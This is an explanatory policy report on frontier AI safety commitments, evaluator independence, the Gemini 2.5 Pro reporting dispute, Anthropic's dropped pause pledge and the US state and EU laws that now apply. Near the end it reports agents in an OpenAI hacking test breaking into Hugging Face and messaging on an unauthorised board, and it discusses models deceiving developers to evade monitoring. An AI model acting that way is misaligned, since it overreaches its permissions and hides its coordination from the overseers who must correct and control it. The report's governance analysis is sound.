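The dates make it much easier to see whether a company is late. However, the deadline for having auditors is a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. The last step is also only an aim. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before letting the auditor see anything.

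### Proposals for stricter audits

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms while the companies need them. In September they published minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that the evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

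OpenAI partly agrees. It said in September that companies and assessors should settle scope and access before testing, disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and leave the findings to the assessors, while companies protect sensitive information. The remaining dispute is mostly about who decides what is sensitive. Companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work. That might prevent leaks, but interviews wouldn't be private if the employee stayed in the room.

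The proposals concern access and independence more than how sure an auditor should be before signing off. Accountants distinguish between levels of assurance. In a limited-assurance review, they say only that they found no sign of a serious error. A reasonable-assurance audit requires more work and lets them give a positive opinion on the accounts. Frontier AI has no widely accepted equivalent. Anthropic's three levels describe how much an evaluator can see, but METR could have employee-like access and still lack the time to examine a particular safeguard properly.

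A similar distinction would help readers of AI audits. After four days with Astra, SecureBio could say that it had found certain abilities, but hardly that no others existed. An embedded team that had read months of training records could say more. The auditor should also say whether its opinion covers the company's conduct or the model's safety. Conduct is easier to audit, because records can show whether a company ran a test. Whether the test predicts real-world behavior is a scientific question, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply outside the settings tested.

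Auditors can check a company's conduct only against clear rules, so companies would first have to rewrite vague clauses, such as those saying they "may consider" a pause.

### Can evaluators be independent?

AI companies choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators see and sometimes pay them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluation that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to carry out. The two companies also have a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms, so a harsh report could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. In an open letter, evaluators argued against this kind of arrangement, and NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

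METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and takes no money from AI companies or their employees, though it does get free use of models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also works out of a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff, and some of the people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement.

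Evaluators reply that the field is small and needs people with rare skills. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry could leave evaluators who are independent but don't know where to look for problems. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise for personal ties, since readers can take them into account. It works less well for a large business interest, which a company could avoid by choosing a different evaluator.

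METR's record also provides some evidence of independence. METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's case in its review of the February report, and Anthropic still gave it employee-level access in October. A company that wanted only praise would probably have chosen a more lenient reviewer. But this is one evaluator and one company, and losing access would hurt METR less than a small firm that relies on contracts. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

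Companies worry that an evaluator with full control over publication could reveal trade secrets or dangerous details. METR reported two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information. Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A narrow list of forbidden subjects, agreed in advance, would protect most secrets while leaving evaluators free to publish unfavourable conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this, but the company reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

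Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should pay for this work in the long run, according to Clubic. That would remove the financial pressure but leave the companies in control of access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power." He said only a legal duty to accept evaluations, with rules on how extensive they must be, would change this. The audit requirement in Illinois is a step in that direction.

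## What happens when a company breaks or changes a promise?

Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken a voluntary commitment, so accusations lead to public arguments. The best-documented one is about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety test results. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report a week later. Google also hadn't answered their questions about whether the British or American government institute had tested the model.

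On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to the news site TechCrunch, saying that the release was "experimental". As TIME summarises her explanation, Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card at the full launch.

This explanation has two weaknesses. Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, so the release wasn't limited. The model also hadn't changed by the time Google documented it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, describes a "preview", but its benchmark scores come from the experimental version of 25 March. Google later corrected the name in the card to "Experimental (03-25)". Google could therefore have published much the same card three weeks earlier.

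The first card also gave little detail. Google reported that the model's rate of breaking its content rules in response to text was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but gave neither rate, so readers could not distinguish a fall from 5% to 1.4% from a fall from 40% to 36.4%. The main safety limitations the card listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The card reported no results on weapons or hacking and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google told them that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

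More information came out over the next five months.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | 34 | Longer card with dangerous-capability results | That they existed |
| 9 May | 45 | Card extended to a newer version of the model | That they existed |
| June | About 80 to 95 | Technical report on the model family | Their subjects, methods and access, but no names |
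| 29 August | 157 | Statement to TIME | The names of UK AISI and three private testers |

The results missing in March would have mattered to anyone deciding in April whether to give the model access to a company network. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous. It found that the model had not reached that level, but still decided to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

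### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter after its volunteers emailed members of parliament. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including a former defence secretary, the Bishop of Oxford and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

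They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and other outsiders tested the model and when.

The signatories complained that a month after release, Google had published only a "minimal" model card. That complaint was out of date by August, because Google had since published its results on dangerous capabilities and several pages on outside testing. But it still hadn't publicly answered the question about governments.

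Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said UK AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March. The reply, as quoted in TIME and in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), contains no timetable for future reports.

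### Which promises did Google break?

The charge that Google reported late is strong, even though neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for model reports. Both covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which millions of people were already using. Google said it had finished its pre-release tests, so it had results it could have published. If it had not finished them, the problem would be worse, because paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires a risk assessment before deployment.

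Google's documents leave some doubt about what it had done by 25 March. In the April card, it wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release" and listed those required by its safety framework among them. In the May version, Google dropped that phrase and explained instead that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. The reasoning is that if one model stays below the early-warning threshold, the next is unlikely to jump past both that threshold and the dangerous level above it. This is a kind of risk assessment, and its conclusion turned out to be right, but it assumes that capabilities grow gradually, which a test of the new model would check. Despite the change of wording, Google may have run the newer tests before release as well.

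The first card, from April, also left out several things Google had promised to report. It has no dangerous-capability results, no adversarial-testing results and no discussion of effects such as bias, all of which White House commitment 6 covers. It lists intended uses but not inappropriate ones, which both sets of commitments call for. Google filled most of these gaps by June, so the fair criticism is that it reported late and in instalments.

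The other strong charge is based on Paragraph VIII, which requires a company to say what role outsiders such as governments played, even if they played none. Google didn't say when Fortune asked directly, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit violation.

Google has a partial defence, because paragraph VIII doesn't require companies to name testers or report on each model separately. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, explains that outside groups designed their own tests, could turn off the safety filters and had access for "a number of weeks". It also summarises what they found on hacking, weapons, deception and radicalisation. This reasonably explains the role of private testers. But Google describes the groups only as civil society and commercial organisations, so a reader would not learn that a government institute had received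 the model. Even if the two exemptions in paragraph VII applied to paragraph VIII, neither could justify this omission, because the information would not have helped an attacker and Google later disclosed it anyway.

The complaint about UK AISI's late access is weaker. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google signed the commitments, and its home government is the US government, even though DeepMind is based in London. UK AISI could still count as an independent evaluator, but Google did not promise in Seoul to use any particular one. If Google broke a promise to the British government, it was more likely the one announced at Bletchley, whose terms remain unpublished.

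A better complaint under paragraph I is that outside testers of any kind may have been brought in too late. Google says that outside testing focused on a version dated 6 May, six weeks after the public got access, and the testers did not examine the final model either. Google could say that it considered earlier outside tests inappropriate or unnecessary, but it would then have to explain why, given that it called the model its most advanced.

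### Other late, thin or missing reports

In 2025, OpenAI also published a safety report late. It released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI told TIME that it had tested the tool rigorously. It could argue that the White House text doesn't apply because deep research was a new product rather than a "new model", but the Seoul commitments also cover systems.

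In April 2025 OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. The scores Google collected for its May card support this. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 83.3% for o3. A model that far behind probably doesn't meet the Seoul definition, which requires a frontier model to "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

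The White House commitments are less helpful to OpenAI. If their threshold stayed at the level of GPT-4, they covered GPT-4.1, which OpenAI promoted as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI had found certain risks in GPT-4o but judged them to be below its threshold for withholding a model. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were also below that threshold.

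Meta's Llama 4, also released in April 2025, shows that publishing a model card on time isn't enough. Critics said the card was about as short and vague as Google's first one. Google could add safeguards to Gemini after further tests, but Meta couldn't add them to copies of Llama 4 that people had already downloaded. Meta therefore had more reason than Google to publish detailed results at release.

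xAI was late with both kinds of document. It met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 only with a draft framework and said it would produce a revised version within three months. The final version is dated 20 August, more than three months after that. Its model card for Grok 4, a model released in July, has the same date. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, so it may have overlooked the card or xAI may have posted it later than the date suggests.

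The clearest breach still open in 2026 is by Z.ai, whose safety framework was sixteen months overdue in June. Google's case is less clear because it depends on what counts as deployment and when a report is due.

### When may a company change its promise?

A company that finds a promise too demanding can also change it. The Seoul signatories wrote that their "approaches" might evolve as the science develops, and that they would publish updates with their reasons. A ban on changes would have been a mistake, because it would have forced companies to keep using tests that no longer measured anything. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates as a normal part of safety frameworks.

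The signatories didn't say how good a company's reasons for changing a promise have to be, or forbid companies to relax a rule just before a new model would break it. The timing and effect of a revision therefore matter, as well as the stated reasons.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same week it released o3 and o4-mini. It stopped treating persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, as a risk to assess before release. It also said it might consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. Some experts praised OpenAI for explaining its decisions more clearly, but the changes alarmed others. Both reactions are understandable, because a company can be open about lowering its standards.

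### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more important change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

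The best argument for this change is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful competitor continued, the public would face a similar danger from the competitor's model, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to spend on safety. This argument fits Amodei's later call for companies to coordinate the pace of development.

Suppose three developers all adopted Anthropic's new condition, and had equally capable models without adequate safeguards. None would have to pause, because none would have a significant lead. The condition removes the duty to stop in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. A lead is also hard to measure, as Epoch AI's overlapping uncertainty ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 showed.

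In Paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. The paragraph contains no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind.

Anthropic has two possible replies. The first relies on the clause on changes, which refers to the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". Read literally, this makes paragraph IV one of the approaches that may evolve, and only the three broad outcomes are fixed. Outcome 1 requires companies to manage risks effectively, and Anthropic could claim that it does this better by staying at the frontier.

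That reading is too broad, because it would let a company drop every specific promise in the text, including the promise to set thresholds, as long as it published a reason. A more natural reading is that companies may change how they carry out the paragraphs, for example by replacing a test or moving a threshold, but are still committed to not building an intolerably dangerous model.

The second reply is that Anthropic may choose its own thresholds. It could set them to count only the danger its model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Anthropic's would add little and could stay below the threshold. The Seoul text may permit this, since it allows companies to use "other relevant risk factors" in defining thresholds. But it also requires thresholds for risks "posed by a model or system", which more naturally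 means all the danger from the model. A threshold that moves whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model would also give the public little protection.

The change therefore conflicts with the most natural reading of paragraph IV. Anthropic has withdrawn its assurance that it would stop if it judged that a model's risks exceeded its thresholds despite all available safeguards. That doesn't mean it has built or released a model that the paragraph forbids, since it would first have to make that judgment.

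Anthropic offered more disclosure alongside the weaker pledge. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and on risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. METR, for example, found that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But critics can only point out that an argument is weak, whereas under the old policy inadequate safeguards were supposed to stop development.

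### What can outsiders do about it?

Bad publicity is the quickest sanction, and it may have had some effect on Google. The first model card appeared a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, and the longer one 11 days after they reported Bankston's criticism. However, Google had called a report "forthcoming" before the first article, and in the first card it promised dangerous-capability results, so it might have published both on the same dates anyway. Google's answer about UK AISI is better evidence that pressure worked, because Google had failed to answer that question before and did so when TIME was preparing to report the lawmakers' letter.

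Campaigners may target a company because it is nearby, even if its record isn't the worst. PauseAI UK was also concerned about other companies, but its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that it had focused on Google because of its proximity. A company without a prominent London office would have been a less convenient target. PauseAI expected more than 100 people at the protest it announced for 30 June 2025, according to its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

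The 60 legislators who signed the letter could add publicity, but they couldn't force Google to do anything without passing a law. Peter Kyle, later the British technology secretary, said while campaigning in 2024 that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration. A threat to legislate puts less pressure on companies if they don't expect anyone to carry it out.

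Customers have more direct influence. A bank that wants to use a new model can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the system card, or require timely safety reports in the contract. The bank could then enforce the promise, even though it would remain voluntary towards everyone else. Individual users can only switch to another chatbot, which they are unlikely to do over a missing document.

Even large customers have limited reason to insist on tests for severe threats. A bank suffers directly if a model leaks its data or gets its figures wrong, but if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, the victims will mostly be other people. So customers will press hardest for the parts of a safety report that concern their own business.

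### Could a broken promise be illegal?

A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences in the United States if a company misleads people about it. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, adopted a policy statement on deception in 1983. Under that statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

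The FTC has used this law against companies that broke voluntary promises. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users by breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order. This sequence suggests that a first case often ends with an order to behave better, and that large penalties follow if the company breaks the order. Private citizens can't sue under the law, but states have their own consumer protection laws.

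AI safety commitments are harder to fit into this law than privacy promises. Facebook made its promises to the people whose data it held, while AI companies made theirs to governments. The FTC would have to show that a company also used the commitments to reassure customers, for instance by advertising them on a product page, and that they mattered to customers' choices. The second requirement is plausible for a hospital that buys a model because its maker promises outside testing, but less so for a student who wants help with an essay.

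Vague promises, such as outside tests "as appropriate", also protect companies, because it is hard to show that a company broke them. Breaking a promise doesn't by itself show that the promise was deceptive when the company made it. Statements about what a company is doing or has already done are easier to check.

Google's August statement shows how such a case might arise. Google wrote that "as part of our development process" its models undergo checks by UK AISI and others, and that Gemini 2.5 "is no exception". Nolan quoted this statement without mentioning that UK AISI received the model only after release, so a reader of her article could easily conclude that the institute had checked it before release. Google could reply that the statement was literally true because it was still developing new versions of Gemini 2.5 at the time. It also gave TIME the missing fact. A literally true statement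 can still mislead, but this is far from proof of illegal deception.

A change of policy is harder to challenge as deceptive if the company announces it openly. After Anthropic published version 3.0, new customers could not reasonably rely on the old pledge to pause. The company would face greater legal risk if it had kept the pledge on its website while privately deciding to ignore it. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to be honest about their policies but no reason to keep strict ones, and it may even encourage them to promise less.

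The FTC is investigating AI developers, but it isn't publicly known whether the investigation concerns deceptive claims. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the probe had been under way for weeks. It could concern what companies told customers, but it could equally concern unfair practices, which the FTC Act forbids separately. For example, the FTC might ask whether a company exposed people to substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid, and it could bring that case even if the company had never signed a voluntary commitment.

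## How do duties set by law differ?

A law binds even companies that made no voluntary commitments, and a government can enforce it without showing that a company misled its customers. Four laws now overlap with the voluntary commitments. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's audits start a year later.

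The European act requires companies to test the most powerful models and lets regulators see the results. The three state acts, which share most of their wording, mainly require companies to publish their safety practices, follow them and describe them truthfully.

| Text | Who it covers | Adversarial testing | What companies must publish, and when | What they may withhold | Who can demand the full text | Maximum penalty |
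|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Signatories, for models above the "current" frontier | Promised | A report on each significant release, with no deadline | Dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose; no justification needed | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments | Signatories, for frontier models | Promised, for severe and novel threats | A safety framework by February 2025; capabilities, limits and uses of models, with no deadline | What would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information; no justification needed | Nobody | None |
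| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk | Required for models posing systemic risk | A summary of training content | Test documentation, which goes to authorities on request | The AI Office and national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure of how the company assesses risk | A safety framework; a report on each model by the day of release | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with a justification | No official has a standing right | $1 million per violation |
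| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California | As in California | No official has a standing right | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | As in California | The auditor; officials get a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

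### Which models and companies?

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties, based mainly on the computing power used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". That higher threshold is under review.

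The states set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $139 million. A model that cost $50 million to train could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties but to none of the state acts.

A compute threshold is easier for a developer to apply than the White House test of whether a model is "more powerful". In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can't escape the act by presenting an upgrade of a large model as a small new one. But a small model trained separately may be below the threshold even if it outperforms the frontier models of two years earlier. Outsiders also often can't check the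 count, because companies seldom disclose their training compute. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

The states also distinguish between developers by revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. Only those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The penalty clauses for these duties cover only these larger developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and published nothing would break the law but face no civil penalty under those clauses. Such a company would be at the frontier, whereas California's legislators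 wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier".

The states define the dangers much more precisely than the Seoul signatories did. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

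The last condition isn't met if a criminal uses a model to find software flaws and supervises the attack closely, because the model is then acting under human oversight. The state definition therefore seems to exclude that kind of help unless the model also escapes someone's control, even though it is one of the five areas that the White House signatories promised to red-team.

### Must a company red-team its model?

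Only the EU act requires adversarial testing. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The same article requires providers to assess and mitigate those risks, so unlike the White House signatories, they can't meet their duty by testing how a model behaves and doing nothing about what they find. The article doesn't specify how many testers a company needs or how long they should have.

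California law requires a large developer to publish a description of how it "approaches" assessing dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards and using outside evaluators. A company could write that it relies on written tests and rarely uses outside evaluators. Publishing that policy might embarrass the company, but the law would not require it to start red-teaming.

However, the state acts make a company's own framework enforceable. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" what it publishes, so a company that promises in its framework to red-team every model for help with biological weapons is legally required to do so. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignores its framework faces only criticism. The drawback is that a strict framework now carries more legal risk than a vague one.

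Companies can limit this risk by keeping their voluntary and legal promises in separate documents, as Anthropic does. If a promise appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy and not in the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53, a prosecutor would have to argue that the voluntary policy is part of the legal framework. Anthropic could reply that it openly kept the two separate.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, although the two laws list the same topics and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks they require as identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. An official could use those words against a framework that only states general intentions.

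All three states let a company change its framework but require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Seoul signatories also promised to explain changes, but without a deadline. Even with the 30-day deadline, a company could relax a rule, release a model that would have broken it, and publish the justification three weeks later.

### What must the public see?

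The clearest improvement on the voluntary texts is the deadline. Under all three state acts, a developer must publish its report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about a model easier to verify.

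These rules largely settle the argument about "experimental" releases that Google made in defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release. The one exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, which clearly covers outside red-teamers. A company might also claim the exception for a public trial that collects feedback, but that would be hard to believe if millions of people were using the model for their ordinary work.

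The state acts require only summaries, so a company can leave out a good deal without formally redacting anything. For instance, it could report that outside evaluators tested for cyberattacks and found no breach of a threshold, but omit that they had only three days to do so. The company would be breaking the law if the omission made the summary materially misleading, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The acts also don't require a company to discuss a model's effects on fairness and bias, which the White House signatories promised to do.

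EU law requires companies to publish less. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a company must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, following an official template. It must also record its testing process and results in technical documentation, which it must give to the authorities on request. Firms that build the model into their own products must receive information about its capabilities and limitations. The article gives the public no right to see results such as the model's performance on a virology test, though companies often publish them for other reasons.

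### What may companies redact, and who sees the rest?

Under the state acts, a company may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The acts are stricter than the Seoul exemption, which lets a signatory leave information out without saying so, but weaker in that they don't require the company to weigh a trade secret against the benefit to society of disclosing it.

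California's act gives no official a standing right to demand the full text that companies keep, although the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the first version of New York's act required developers to make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The legislature replaced that version in March 2026, and the new one has no such clause, but it authorises a new office in the state's financial regulator to write further rules. The office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

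EU authorities may demand a company's technical documentation, and the company can't refuse on the grounds that it contains trade secrets. The authorities must then treat the documentation as confidential. This resembles the sharing with trusted actors that the Seoul signatories described, except that the authority decides whether to ask. European officials can therefore learn more than officials in California, but the public is entitled to learn more about safety tests in California than in the EU.

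California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public doesn't receive these summaries. They are due every three months by default, but a company can set another reasonable schedule. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule. The White House commitments mostly left out models used internally.

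Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition is narrow, and most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

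For example, no one was reported dead or injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, but unauthorised communication isn't necessarily deception, and a prosecutor would also have to show that it increased the risk of catastrophe. The break-in happened during a test, but that would not settle whether OpenAI had to report it, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to tempt the agents to escape supervision.

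SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks if they reveal serious dangers or breaches of the act. But it protects them only when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, not an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee who discloses too much to an evaluator may therefore have little protection under this section, even if the company invited the evaluator.

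### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on companies' own reports to having someone verify them. From 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. Those rules require a company to follow its framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's promises with its records, but a company with a weak framework can still pass. No voluntary text clearly requires such a comparison.

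Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls, and describes its methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The White House Accord of September 2026 has no comparable promise to publish.

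The company chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The ban on financial interests clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the company. It's less clear whether the ban rules out a firm that sells the company's models to its own clients, a relationship like the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

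The company sends state officials the redacted copy of the auditor's report, and it may keep the permitted redactions even when they ask for access. But another clause exempts "any unredacted version" held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one. The act doesn't explain how they would get it.

### How can a voluntary code show compliance with a law?

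The EU AI Act is too general for a company to know exactly what to test or record, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but every provider within scope must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A company that follows the code can rely on it to show the Commission that it meets those duties. A company that doesn't must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

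Suppose two companies each release a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first signs the code and keeps its testing records in the form the code describes. The second declines to sign and invents its own method. The act allows this, and the second company's method may be better, but the company has to persuade the Commission that it is adequate. If neither company had done any adversarial testing, both would have broken Article 55, even though the first had signed the code.

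The code doesn't give signatories complete legal protection. Only compliance with a European harmonised standard, an official technical standard written to support the law, creates a formal presumption that a company meets the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission could still find that they had applied it badly.

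Companies sign both the Seoul commitments and the code voluntarily. They could ignore the Seoul commitments without having to explain themselves to anyone, but if they ignored the code, they would still owe the Commission an explanation.

### What can regulators do, and since when?

The EU's duties carried no fines in their first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website.

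The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91 of the act. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. It must also state the fines for failing to give access, according to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*.

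Under the voluntary commitments, no British or American government tester can insist on evaluating a model. When Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, the institute had to accept the refusal. The AI Office could insist on evaluating a model covered by the act, although its powers don't require every company to submit each model for government testing before release.

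The Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can also ask for measures to reduce that risk, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. An evaluation can therefore lead to changes in a model's safeguards, while a red team working under the White House commitments can only advise the company.

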